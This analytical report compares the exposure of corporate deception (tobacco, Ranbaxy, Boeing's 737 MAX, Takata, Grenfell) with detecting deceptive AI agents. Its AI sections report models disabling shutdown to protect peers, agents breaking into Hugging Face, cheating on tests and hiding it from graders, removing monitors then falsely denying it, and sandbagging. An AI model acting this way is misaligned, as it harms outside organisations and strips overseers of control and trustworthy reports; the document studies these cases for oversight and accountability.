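Jeffrey Wigand became head of research at the American tobacco company Brown & Williamson in 1989, at about $300,000 a year. He took the job to develop a safer cigarette, according to *The Man Who Knew Too Much* (Brenner, 1996). After company scientists met to discuss health risks, he says, a company lawyer had the minutes cut from about 15 pages to three. He came to believe that executives knew nicotine was addictive but denied it in public. He also objected to coumarin, a flavouring in the company's pipe tobacco that causes tumours in laboratory animals, and says the company's president told him removing it would hurt sales.

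The company fired Wigand on 24 March 1993 and, he testified, never returned his scientific diary. 60 Minutes' *Jeffrey Wigand Ph.D* (1996) reported that it then sued him for discussing his severance package and cut off his severance pay and his family's health benefits. One of his daughters needed daily care. He got the benefits back by signing a stricter, lifelong confidentiality agreement. When he began to talk to investigators in 1994, anonymous callers threatened his children. A public relations man working for the company's lawyers later spread accusations of shoplifting, fraud and domestic abuse against him.

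Brown & Williamson called Wigand a liar and denied his account of conversations with its president. Some of the personal accusations had a basis, including one about a violent quarrel with his wife that the two describe differently, but they had little to do with what he said about cigarettes. Firms often attack an insider personally because they cannot easily attack the evidence. Wigand's best evidence was in the company's own files, but documents that a paralegal took from a law firm independently supported his claims.

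The confidentiality agreement also led CBS to hold back an interview it recorded with Wigand in August 1995, because the network's management feared that Brown & Williamson would sue it for helping him break the contract. Wigand was able to speak despite the agreement by giving sworn testimony in November, in a lawsuit that Mississippi had brought against the tobacco companies. After the *Wall Street Journal* published the testimony, CBS broadcast the interview in February 1996. The tobacco companies dropped their suits against him as part of a wider settlement in June 1997, according to PBS.

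No reward was available to Wigand. He said he would probably have found another job and gone away if Brown & Williamson had left him alone. The company's attempt to guarantee his silence seems to have contributed a good deal to his decision to speak out.

### Do rewards and protection increase reporting?

Dyck and colleagues found that employees were the first to expose fraud far more often in healthcare, where qui tam suits are common, but industries differ in many other ways. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) studied the False Claims Act itself, using court decisions that changed how much whistleblowers could expect to gain. When the incentives were stronger, people filed more suits, the government joined a larger share of them, and a larger share settled. If money had mainly attracted opportunists, those shares should have fallen.

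Employees are also more likely to report when losing their job would cost them less. *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) found that employees made more complaints about workplace safety after unemployment benefits increased. The people who complained already knew about the hazards and had kept quiet at least partly because they could not afford to be fired.

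A safety complaint is easier to make than an accusation of fraud against senior management. A modest rise in unemployment pay would have done little to reassure Thakur, who hired a guard for his home, or Wigand, who started carrying a gun. Protection may do most to encourage reports of moderate seriousness, while employees may need a reward large enough to replace a career's earnings before they report the most serious cases.

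### Why insiders stay silent, and why secrets still leak

Many people at Ranbaxy knew something about the manipulation. Thakur called it common knowledge among senior managers, although a former company official disputes parts of his account. Kathy Spreen, a doctor in the American office, became suspicious when the blood-concentration data for two of the company's drugs matched the brand-name data perfectly, which does not happen with real measurements. When she asked for the underlying data, she received excuses. She spent more than a year trying to persuade executives to follow the rules, then resigned in June 2005. Congressional investigators later subpoenaed her and she told them her story, but nothing resulted from it.

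Her reaction was more typical than Thakur's. Employees who resign ease their consciences, but the fraud continues without the people most likely to object. Others saw only part of what was happening. For years, executives flying to India carried suitcases of brand-name drugs, and some of them thought this was meant to save time or shipping costs. Eban could not establish what the drugs were for. A company lawyer looked into one such shipment in 2009 and reported it to the top American executives, who told him to drop the matter, and he wrote a memo for the file.

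Employees also stay silent because they reasonably guess that reporting will not work. Employees who spoke to the FDA then saw the company win new approvals, and anyone still working there could conclude that reporting had failed. Pay also keeps people quiet. Wigand admitted that for some time he took his salary and did his job.

Even so, each additional participant increases the risk of exposure. If each of 20 insiders independently has a 1% chance of reporting in any year, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, in one year and about 87% over ten years.

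Frauds last longer than the calculation suggests because real insiders do not decide independently, since they share a boss and see the same colleague punished, and because a report does not guarantee exposure. But insiders differ in ways that a company can't fully control. At Ranbaxy, one executive objected to false filings because he did not intend to spend time "in a European prison". A project manager refused to carry drug samples to India, and the company had to find someone else. Every former executive whom Eban interviewed had privately stopped taking Ranbaxy's medicines. Thakur's son had run a fever for three days on a Ranbaxy antibiotic, which the company could not have planned for. These people had separate consciences, careers and legal risks, and the company had to keep all of them quiet.

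### Staff at the developer

When an AI agent deceives its developer, no one at the company knows at first, whereas managers at Ranbaxy knew about the deception there. Staff can become witnesses only after something leads them to read a transcript that shows the deception. They are then better placed than Thakur was, because they can copy the complete record.

Their position becomes difficult if the developer decides to keep the finding to itself, and then depends on whether the law protects the person who reports it. Three legal systems are relevant.

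California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers the companies that train the most capable models. They may not punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the act. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Developers must notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is close to a legal duty to report a deceptive agent, though developers have a lot of discretion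 over what counts as materially higher.

The act's special protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer elsewhere in the company who comes across an incriminating transcript has to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law.

The European Union's AI Act applies the bloc's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive forbids retaliation against workers, including contractors and former staff, and lets them report to a public authority without first telling their employer.

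The United States has no equivalent federal protection specific to AI, only proposed bills. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the effort to strengthen the False Claims Act in 1986, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report AI security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law or a failure to respond to substantial dangers, and would stop employers from using contracts to waive those rights.

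None of the three offers a reward. An AI researcher may hold much of their wealth in the employer's shares, and so have more to lose by reporting than Thakur did. Contracts have also been an obstacle at AI companies, as they were for Wigand. OpenAI dropped a clause in May 2024 after the news site Vox reported that departing staff risked losing vested equity unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

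### Other AI agents as witnesses

Companies increasingly run several agents together, and one agent may see what another is doing. In principle, it could play a role similar to that of an employee who notices a colleague's misconduct. It has access to the facts, and it does not need a salary or fear dismissal as employees do.

Most experiments so far have examined whether agents report misconduct by people. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 described an early example. In tests where the model had command-line access and was told to act boldly, it sometimes reacted to apparent serious wrongdoing by locking the users responsible out of systems and e-mailing the media and law enforcement. Two later benchmarks measure this behaviour. SnitchBench counts how often agents contact authorities or the media when they find evidence of great harm, and WhistleBench also counts unauthorised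 writing to files as reporting, according to *AI Snitches Get Glitches* (2026).

*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal et al., 2025) tested agents in staged cases of corporate misconduct. Reporting rates differed widely between model families. Agents reported less often when their assigned task was more complex, and when they had more tools and a detailed workflow to follow. Instructions that nudged agents to act morally raised the rate substantially.

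Reporting fell when agents had complicated tasks, many tools and a set workflow, as agents doing real work usually do. Whoever writes the instructions can also change how willing a model is to object. *AI Snitches Get Glitches* found that simple changes to the prompt were enough to make frontier models carry out surveillance they normally refuse to do.

An agent may also protect another agent. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, tested seven models in scenarios where doing the assigned job would lead to another model's shutdown. The researchers told them only about their past dealings with the other model and did not ask them to protect it. Some deliberately introduced errors into their work, disabled the shutdown mechanism or tried to copy the other model's weights (the numbers that make it up) to safety. Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown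 about 15% of the time when the other model had been uncooperative, and almost always when it had been cooperative.

These scenarios are contrived, and a model may have been playing the part the story seemed to call for. But the result matters for anyone who plans to use one agent to watch another, because the watching agent would face the same choice as the model in the experiment. Events outside the laboratory suggest the same thing, though less clearly. About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

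Unlike a regulator dealing with employees, a developer can give a second model an AI agent's transcript, instruct it to look for false statements, and check its answers against cases in which people already know the truth. A model assigned to report is much closer to an auditor than to a whistleblower, so the experiments on spontaneous reporting provide little evidence of how well it would do.

### Are copies of one model independent witnesses?

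Developers run many copies of the same model at once, so the agents working alongside a deceptive agent are often copies of it. Whether having more copies makes a report more likely depends on why a copy would stay silent.

One argument for counting copies of an AI agent separately is that each works from its own instructions and record of events, and does not automatically know what the others have done. Models also respond with some randomness, so one copy may disclose what another concealed in the same situation. Investigators can question the copies separately, as police do with suspects, and compare their answers. If each of 100 copies independently had a 1% chance of reporting, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

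The argument against is that copies share the disposition that produces the decision. Suppose training has a 1% chance of producing a model that always reports and a 99% chance of producing one that never does. Before testing, each copy again has a 1% chance of reporting, but because all the copies behave alike, the chance that at least one of the 100 reports is still 1%. Ranbaxy's managers had been to different schools, worked for different companies and had different things to lose, and copies of a model don't differ in these ways.

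The second argument seems to me stronger for deliberate concealment, and the first for cases that depend on what a copy happens to know. Copies can notice different facts but still be poor checks on each other's motives. A developer can measure how much copies vary by putting many of them in the same situation, changing small details and counting how often the answers differ. If a model conceals in every version of the situation, running more copies does not make it more likely that one will report.

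Using a model from another company helps, but less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Companies train on much of the same text, so their models may miss the same suspicious statements.

### Training an agent to confess

The agent itself could also report what it did. In *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 to write a second message after its answer, a confession that lists the instructions it was supposed to follow and states whether it followed them. A separate grader scores the confession only on honesty, and the score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer. A model that cheated on a task therefore loses no reward in training by admitting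 it.

This resembles the immunity that prosecutors offer a participant in a crime who testifies, except that the model can keep what it gained by cheating. The researchers then tested the model in situations designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as breaking instructions or exploiting flaws in a task's scoring. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

The figure comes from tests in which the researchers could tell independently whether the model had misbehaved. When nobody can tell, a confession that reports no misbehaviour might come from an honest agent or from one that has learned which admissions the grader can check. Training also rewards the model for what the grader believes, so a false confession that convinces the grader gets the same reward as a true one. A model also can't report failures it doesn't recognise.

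A confession is most useful when it shows investigators where to look. Thakur's anonymous e-mail achieved nothing, but his later information worked because it told inspectors which records to open. If an agent admits in one line that it never ran a check, the developer knows what to look for in the transcript and can confirm the admission without having to trust the agent.

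## Accidents and the investigations that follow

An accident can expose a product that has passed every inspection, and unlike whistleblowing, it does not depend on somebody choosing to speak. The product fails in ordinary use and leaves physical evidence that outsiders can collect and measure.

Aviation is the clearest example of what follows an accident, because governments have agreed on the procedure. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation, the country where an airliner crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built and operated the aircraft take part. Investigators secure the wreckage and look for two recorders. One records cockpit sound, and the other logs readings and control movements, at least 88 of them on recent airliners under American rules. Investigators can also demand maintenance and design records, and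 they normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days. Public fear after a crash also gives regulators, legislators and prosecutors a reason to ask the manufacturer for files nobody had requested before.

### What Boeing told the FAA about its software

The Boeing 737 MAX entered airline service in 2017. Boeing presented it as an update of the older 737 that would need little extra pilot training, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families* (2026). Boeing had a financial stake in this because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the airline's pilots had to train in a simulator.

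The MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, tended to push the nose up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to bring the nose down. It acted when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time.

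In March 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let Boeing leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual. He wrote that it operated only far outside normal flight. But Boeing was making MCAS more powerful, increasing how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees and letting it act at the low speeds typical just after take-off. Some FAA test staff knew of the change, but the group that decides on pilot training did not.

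In November 2016 Forkner saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. He told a colleague in a chat message that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". In January 2017 he again asked the FAA to delete MCAS from its material. The agency's training report, published that July, did not mention MCAS, and the manuals did not explain it to pilots. If the message means what it seems to, his earlier request, in March 2016, was an honest error, but the January request was knowingly misleading. Forkner's lawyers have argued that he was complaining in the message about a faulty simulator.

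According to later congressional findings reported by Business Jet Traveler, Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The same findings state that Boeing failed to disclose that an alert warning pilots when the two sensors disagree did not work on about 80% of the fleet. The FAA had certified the alert as a standard feature.

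### Two crashes in five months

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. Searchers found the flight data recorder within days. Its data showed that flight-control software had pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the crew tried to raise it, because one sensor was reading about 20 degrees too high. On 10 November Boeing described the software, MCAS, to airlines by name, and many pilots learned for the first time that their aircraft had it.

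The recorder had exposed the software's existence within two weeks, but it had not settled how dangerous the software was. Boeing maintained that pilots could have stopped it by following an existing procedure. The FAA reminded pilots of the procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared a fix. An FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

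Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. China grounded the MAX the next day. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when satellite tracking and a part from the wreckage indicated a flight path similar to Lion Air's. US airlines could not fly the aircraft again until the FAA cleared it in November 2020.

Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond, a badly calibrated replacement sensor, gaps in the maintenance records and the crew's handling of the emergency. Ethiopia's report, published in December 2022, concentrated on MCAS, and the American National Transportation Safety Board objected that it neglected the crew's actions. Neither team was responsible for determining whether anyone at Boeing had lied, because under Annex 13 the sole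 purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

### Congress and the employee messages

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee spent 18 months investigating the Boeing 737 MAX. Its staff reviewed about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed at least two dozen Boeing and FAA employees, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. The committee identified five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020): production pressure, faulty design and performance assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. "Conflicted representation" refers to Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf.

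The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that the Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so the report's language should be read with some caution. However, its evidence is mostly documents and interviews, and it includes points in Boeing's favour. For example, it called Boeing's silence about the 10-second test inexcusable but accepted that no rule had required the company to share the result.

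Boeing gave Forkner's chat messages to the Justice Department in February 2019, before the second crash. The FAA did not receive them until October, and its administrator demanded an explanation. In January 2020 Boeing released more than 100 further pages, in which one employee wrote that the MAX was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". The press quoted that line widely, but it is weak evidence of deception because it shows contempt for the product without indicating what Boeing had told the FAA. Forkner's message is stronger evidence because he wrote it between his two requests to the regulator.

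### The criminal case

The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States by misleading the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing reformed and paid about $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors charged only one individual, Forkner, and a Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022.

The victims' families challenged the agreement. Their lawyer, Paul Cassell, writes in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that Judge Reed O'Connor accepted that the passengers were victims of the crime, because if Boeing had been honest, the FAA would have required training that would have prevented the crashes. In 2023 O'Connor said the offence "may properly be considered the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", but found he had no power to undo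 the agreement.

Another accident reopened the case when a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight on 5 January 2024, two days before the three years ran out. Prosecutors decided in May that Boeing had broken its promises, and the company agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea's terms. In May 2025 the Justice Department, by then under a new administration, dropped its demand for a guilty plea. Boeing instead agreed to a fine of $243.6 million, $444.5 million more for the families and $455 million of spending on compliance and safety, according to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). Prosecutors argued that a trial risked an acquittal.

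O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025, although he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability to ensure the safety of the flying public". The Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 31 March 2026, and in May it refused to rehear the families' appeals (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Neither Boeing nor any of its employees has been convicted over the 346 deaths.

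### Takata's airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators with ammonium nitrate, a propellant that breaks down after years of heat and humidity. Damaged propellant could burst the metal casing and spray fragments at the driver. An inflator ruptured in a Honda in Alabama in 2004, and Takata and Honda treated it as an isolated case. Honda began its first recall, of about 4,000 cars, in 2008. Ruptures have killed more than two dozen people in the United States, where the recalls grew to tens of millions of inflators.

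Engineers hired by carmakers traced the ruptures of Takata's airbag inflators to the propellant and moisture. Takata's deception came out separately, through its own records, which showed that its staff had given carmakers false test data from about 2000 and that executives had discussed the alterations in e-mails. Takata pleaded guilty to wire fraud in 2017 and agreed to pay $1 billion. Legally, the main victims of the fraud were the carmakers that had relied on its tests.

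### Grenfell Tower

Fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, on 14 June 2017 and killed 72 people. A refurbishment had covered the building in panels with a plastic core, over combustible insulation. The government set up a public inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents. The inquiry published its final findings on 4 September 2024.

The chairman, Martin Moore-Bick, blamed "systematic dishonesty" among the makers of the cladding and insulation, in a passage that the NZ Herald quotes. Three companies came in for most of the criticism:

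- Arconic made the panels. It hid "very poor" fire test results from certifiers and the public, according to Global Insulation. The results concerned panels folded into the hollow shape that the tower's builders used.
- Celotex made most of the insulation. It passed a large fire test in 2014 on a rig that contained fire-resisting boards, and then left the boards out of its description of the test. The inquiry found that the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was "complicit".
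- Kingspan made a small part of the insulation. It sold the product for tall buildings for years on the strength of a 2005 test, although it had since changed the product's composition.

Arconic denies that it concealed anything from certifiers or customers.

Builders and councils usually saw certificates rather than the tests themselves, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* describes how these certificates became a powerful marketing tool. The British Board of Agrément had certified Arconic's panels and Kingspan's insulation, and Local Authority Building Control had certified both insulation products. The inquiry criticised both certifiers. An ordinary inspection would have relied on their certificates, but after the fire they too were questioned by a judge who had the right to see their files.

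### Causes, intent and slow harm

In all three cases, the physical evidence established what had failed, and documents or testimony established who knew. A flight recorder, for example, can't show what a Boeing pilot wrote to a regulator in 2017. Even an inquiry with full access to the files may not decide who is guilty. The British statute governing the Grenfell inquiry, for instance, bars it from ruling on criminal or civil liability.

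Investigators can also mistake the cause of an accident, even when the harm is obvious. When Hien Tran died in Florida in 2014 after a minor collision, detectives first suspected a stabbing because the wounds in her neck did not look like crash injuries. The wounds came from a Takata airbag, but it took a recall notice to make the connection.

Lung cancer from smoking appears decades after the first cigarette, one patient at a time, and some non-smokers get it too, so there is no single event to investigate. If a product doubles the risk of a disease that would otherwise affect 1 in 100 people, 200 of every 10,000 users fall ill instead of 100, and no doctor can tell which 100 the product harmed. A statistician has to find the excess by comparing large groups. A firm that hides a slow harm can therefore keep disputing it for much longer than Boeing could dispute MCAS's role in the 737 MAX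 crashes.

### How the attack on Hugging Face came to light

AI agents also had accidents in 2026. The largest involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion through its own monitoring but did not know whose model was responsible.

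The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing them on hacking tasks, but its staff didn't know that yet either. On 17 July they contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led them to suspicious activity by agents on OpenAI's own systems, which they did not connect to the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left, and contacted the company again. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. From this, the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same event, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

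OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, and agents going online without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who handled a further incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Volkswagen's odd readings in Colorado had been handled in much the same way.

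OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the model's chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes before acting), would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company bases this claim on running the monitor afterwards, on a case whose outcome it already knew. The monitor did not cover these tests at the time.

The break-in also exposed much more misconduct than deception. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to find answers to the test, and some tried to hide their cheating from the automated grader. The company found little evidence that they tried to fool human reviewers. Investigators could not have learned this from the damage at Hugging Face, and had to read what the agents wrote, as prosecutors had to read Boeing's messages.

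### Other incidents in 2026

Anthropic followed on 30 July, disclosing that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. It announced a fourth case in September (Muncaster, 2026, *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*). Meta and Google acknowledged breaches by their own models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* points out that these companies blamed misconfigured tests, while OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions.

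In other cases outsiders noticed first. In early September Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over pages of a wiki and used them to swap tips on cheating in tests (Gizmodo and Fortune, 2026). OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this. The company said in a statement, reprinted in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, that it had historically treated such behaviour as a matter for research publications and had no standard for disclosing incidents.

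On 28 September the research lab Transluce reported failed attempts to hack the website of Library and Archives Canada, the first of which had occurred four months earlier. The attempts resembled the activity of OpenAI's agents, but Transluce could not confidently attribute them to the company.

The Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) covers two later disclosures by Anthropic. On 9 October the company reported that one of its models had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. On 23 October it reported that another model, Mythos 5, had invented identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. The UK AI Security Institute was testing the model at the time on what should have been a simulated network. The second case is plainly deception, and it targeted a real person outside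 the test.

OpenAI also published four cases from June, three of which it discovered only in August or September, according to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, an article in the Romanian outlet Financiarul that relays Fortune. In one case, an agent paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency. In another, an agent took 147,451 rows of non-public data from an organisation and did not tell its evaluators.

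The access to Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the public health insurer, also dates from June. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California's lawsuit against OpenAI lists this access and alleges that the models reached non-public data.

| Incident | When it happened (2026) | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
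|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9–13 July | Hugging Face | Early signs in late May, connection made 20 July | Break-in 16 July, OpenAI's role 21 July |
| Three breaches in evaluations (Anthropic) | From April | Apparently Anthropic | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Fourth breach (Anthropic) | Unclear | Anthropic | By early September | Early September |
| Wiki takeover (OpenAI) | Before September | Unclear; outside researchers made it public | OpenAI did not say | Early September |
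| Canadian archive website (OpenAI suspected) | 28 May and 9 June | Transluce | Link unconfirmed | 28 September |
| Australian government websites (OpenAI) | June | Unclear | Unclear | By 16 November |
| Payment from a stranger's wallet (OpenAI) | 26 June | OpenAI | September | Autumn |
| False tip to Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | Apparently Anthropic | By 9 October | 9 October |
| Fake identities (Anthropic) | Summer | Unclear | By 23 October | 23 October |
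| Escape during a training run (OpenAI) | 20 September | OpenAI | Within minutes | By 25 September |
| Removal of a monitor, then a false denial (OpenAI) | By 6 October | OpenAI | 6 October | Autumn |

The public heard within days when the harm struck an organisation with good monitoring. The quieter incidents of May and June took three months or more to become public. Detection seems to have sped up after July, but stopping the agents still took longer than detecting them. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports California's allegation that, in the September escape, OpenAI's systems flagged the behaviour within minutes but the run continued for another two hours.

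### Investigators without a crash site

An AI developer's transcripts are much like a flight recorder's data, but they may also show an agent's reasons, which no recorder on a Boeing 737 MAX could. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes tried to erase or alter their logs, but that no attempt it observed had affected the copies its graders and monitors use.

However, the developer owns this recorder and decides who reads it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to review the Hugging Face attack, but only the events of 7 to 13 July. Those dates excluded the May and June warnings. According to OpenAI's report, the security firm CrowdStrike was retained to assist the company's lawyers, an arrangement that can bring an expert's work under attorney-client privilege. There was no equivalent of the Indonesian investigators, who did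 not need an invitation from Boeing.

State governments have since tried to get the records. The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent* reported that fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve them. Alabama and California issued subpoenas. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI answered the subpoena with a 14-page letter and no documents (YAC News, *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents*, 2026). The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although it had publicly reported 27 incidents.

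No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has been transparent with Bonta's office and the suit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. The 80 cases were not 80 successful attacks, and the company may have published fewer because it was still reviewing them or thought them minor. If a court found that OpenAI had misled the public about the number, the deception would be the company's, not its agents'.

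### Searching old transcripts

After July the developers went back through their records. OpenAI reviewed millions of past runs with improved monitors, and by late September it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have affected them. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating that many incidents.

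This resembles the scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's former clients after Enron, which Dyck and colleagues used to estimate how much fraud normally goes undetected. The comparison is this report's own. In both cases a scandal led people to re-examine past conduct, and they found much that routine checks had missed. Of the four June incidents that OpenAI published together, ordinary monitoring had caught at most one by the end of July. A detection rate of one in four would be close to the one third that Dyck and colleagues estimated, but four cases that a company chose to publish can't support an estimate.

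The economists also had a comparison group, companies that Andersen had not audited, whereas no developer has published an equivalent. The new auditors were checking another firm's work, while OpenAI was reviewing its own conduct. OpenAI also tuned its monitors to the kinds of behaviour seen in the Hugging Face attack, so its search was good at finding more break-ins and unauthorised messages but provides little evidence about other kinds of deception.

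### Deceptions that cause no accident

In October OpenAI reported that an agent had removed a monitoring component while moving a program to a new system, then told its user that it had not. Another agent had switched off alerts to the security team. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes both cases. Nothing failed as a result, since a program runs just as well without a monitor, and the user had no reason to doubt the answer. Cases like these are catalogued because somebody read the record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly went against a user's intention, and 25 of them combined overstepping with deception.

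Several other deceptions would be just as hard to notice. An agent could claim to have checked data when it hadn't, and the data could happen to be correct. It could fabricate a plausible research result that nobody repeats. It could deliberately perform badly in a test of dangerous abilities, so that its developer released it with weak safeguards. A model that recognises when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. Slightly slanted advice to millions of users would, like smoking, harm each person a little, and no single bad decision could be traced to the model.

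Some of these deceptions would eventually cause visible harm, but too late for anyone to trace it. When the agent in the earlier example moved 40,000 customer records and hid 300 failures, the loss would surface only when an affected customer called a year later. The company would probably blame a software fault, and the transcript that could correct this mistake might no longer exist.

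## Lawsuits that force documents into the open

In American civil courts, a person with a valid claim against a company can force it to hand over records it could otherwise keep secret, including those that would expose a deception. This happens during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must give the other its relevant documents. A judge can punish a side that refuses.

Dyck and colleagues found that lawyers are rarely the first to expose a fraud, probably because people usually sue once they suspect something. Lawsuits are much better at producing proof of intent than at uncovering the fraud in the first place.

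### How discovery works

1. The plaintiff files a complaint, which sets out what the company did and which law it broke. A judge can dismiss a weak complaint before the company has to hand over anything, so the plaintiff needs some evidence at the start.
2. Each side sends the other requests for documents, usually by subject. Lawyers can also question witnesses under oath before the trial, in sessions called depositions.
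3. The company produces the documents or objects to the request. If it objects, the plaintiff can ask the judge to compel it.
4. The company may withhold papers under attorney-client privilege, or under a related rule that protects material lawyers prepare for litigation. It normally has to list what it withholds, so that the plaintiff can dispute the claim.
5. The judge may issue a protective order, which stops the plaintiff from showing the documents to anyone outside the case.
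6. The case goes to trial, where documents shown to the jury usually become public, or it settles. After a settlement the remaining documents stay private unless the terms provide otherwise.

A company with enough money can fight at every one of these steps, and the tobacco companies did so for four decades.

### Forty years without documents

A smoker first sued the tobacco industry in 1954, soon after studies had linked cigarettes to lung cancer. By 1994 the industry had still not paid damages or a settlement to any smoker. *Decades of Deceit* (Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton, 1999) attributes this largely to the companies' success in hiding their files. The three represented Minnesota in the case that ended this record, so their account is partisan, but they cite the internal papers by number and anyone can now look them up.

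In 1960 a jury decided for the tobacco companies in *Lartigue*, and the judge was sure that the jurors had not accepted that smoking caused the smoker's cancer. Claude Teague, a scientist at R.J. Reynolds, had written in 1953 that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between smoking and cancer. In 1958 three British scientists toured the American companies and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. The plaintiff's lawyers had neither document. Having them might not have won the case, but the companies could hardly have argued causation in the same way.

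In 1970 a tobacco industry lawyer warned Brown & Williamson that evidence of what the companies knew would have a devastating effect on a judge and jury. The industry's lawyers made discovery as slow and expensive as they could. In a 1988 memo, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote that the company had won its cases by making plaintiffs spend all their money.

In the 1980s, a court in New Jersey forced tobacco companies to release the first few thousand pages of their confidential papers in a case called *Cipollone*. In a companion case, Judge H. Lee Sarokin found initial evidence of crime or fraud and rejected the companies' claims of privilege. An appeals court overturned his ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case. In 1993, after ten years, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw because it could not afford to go on.

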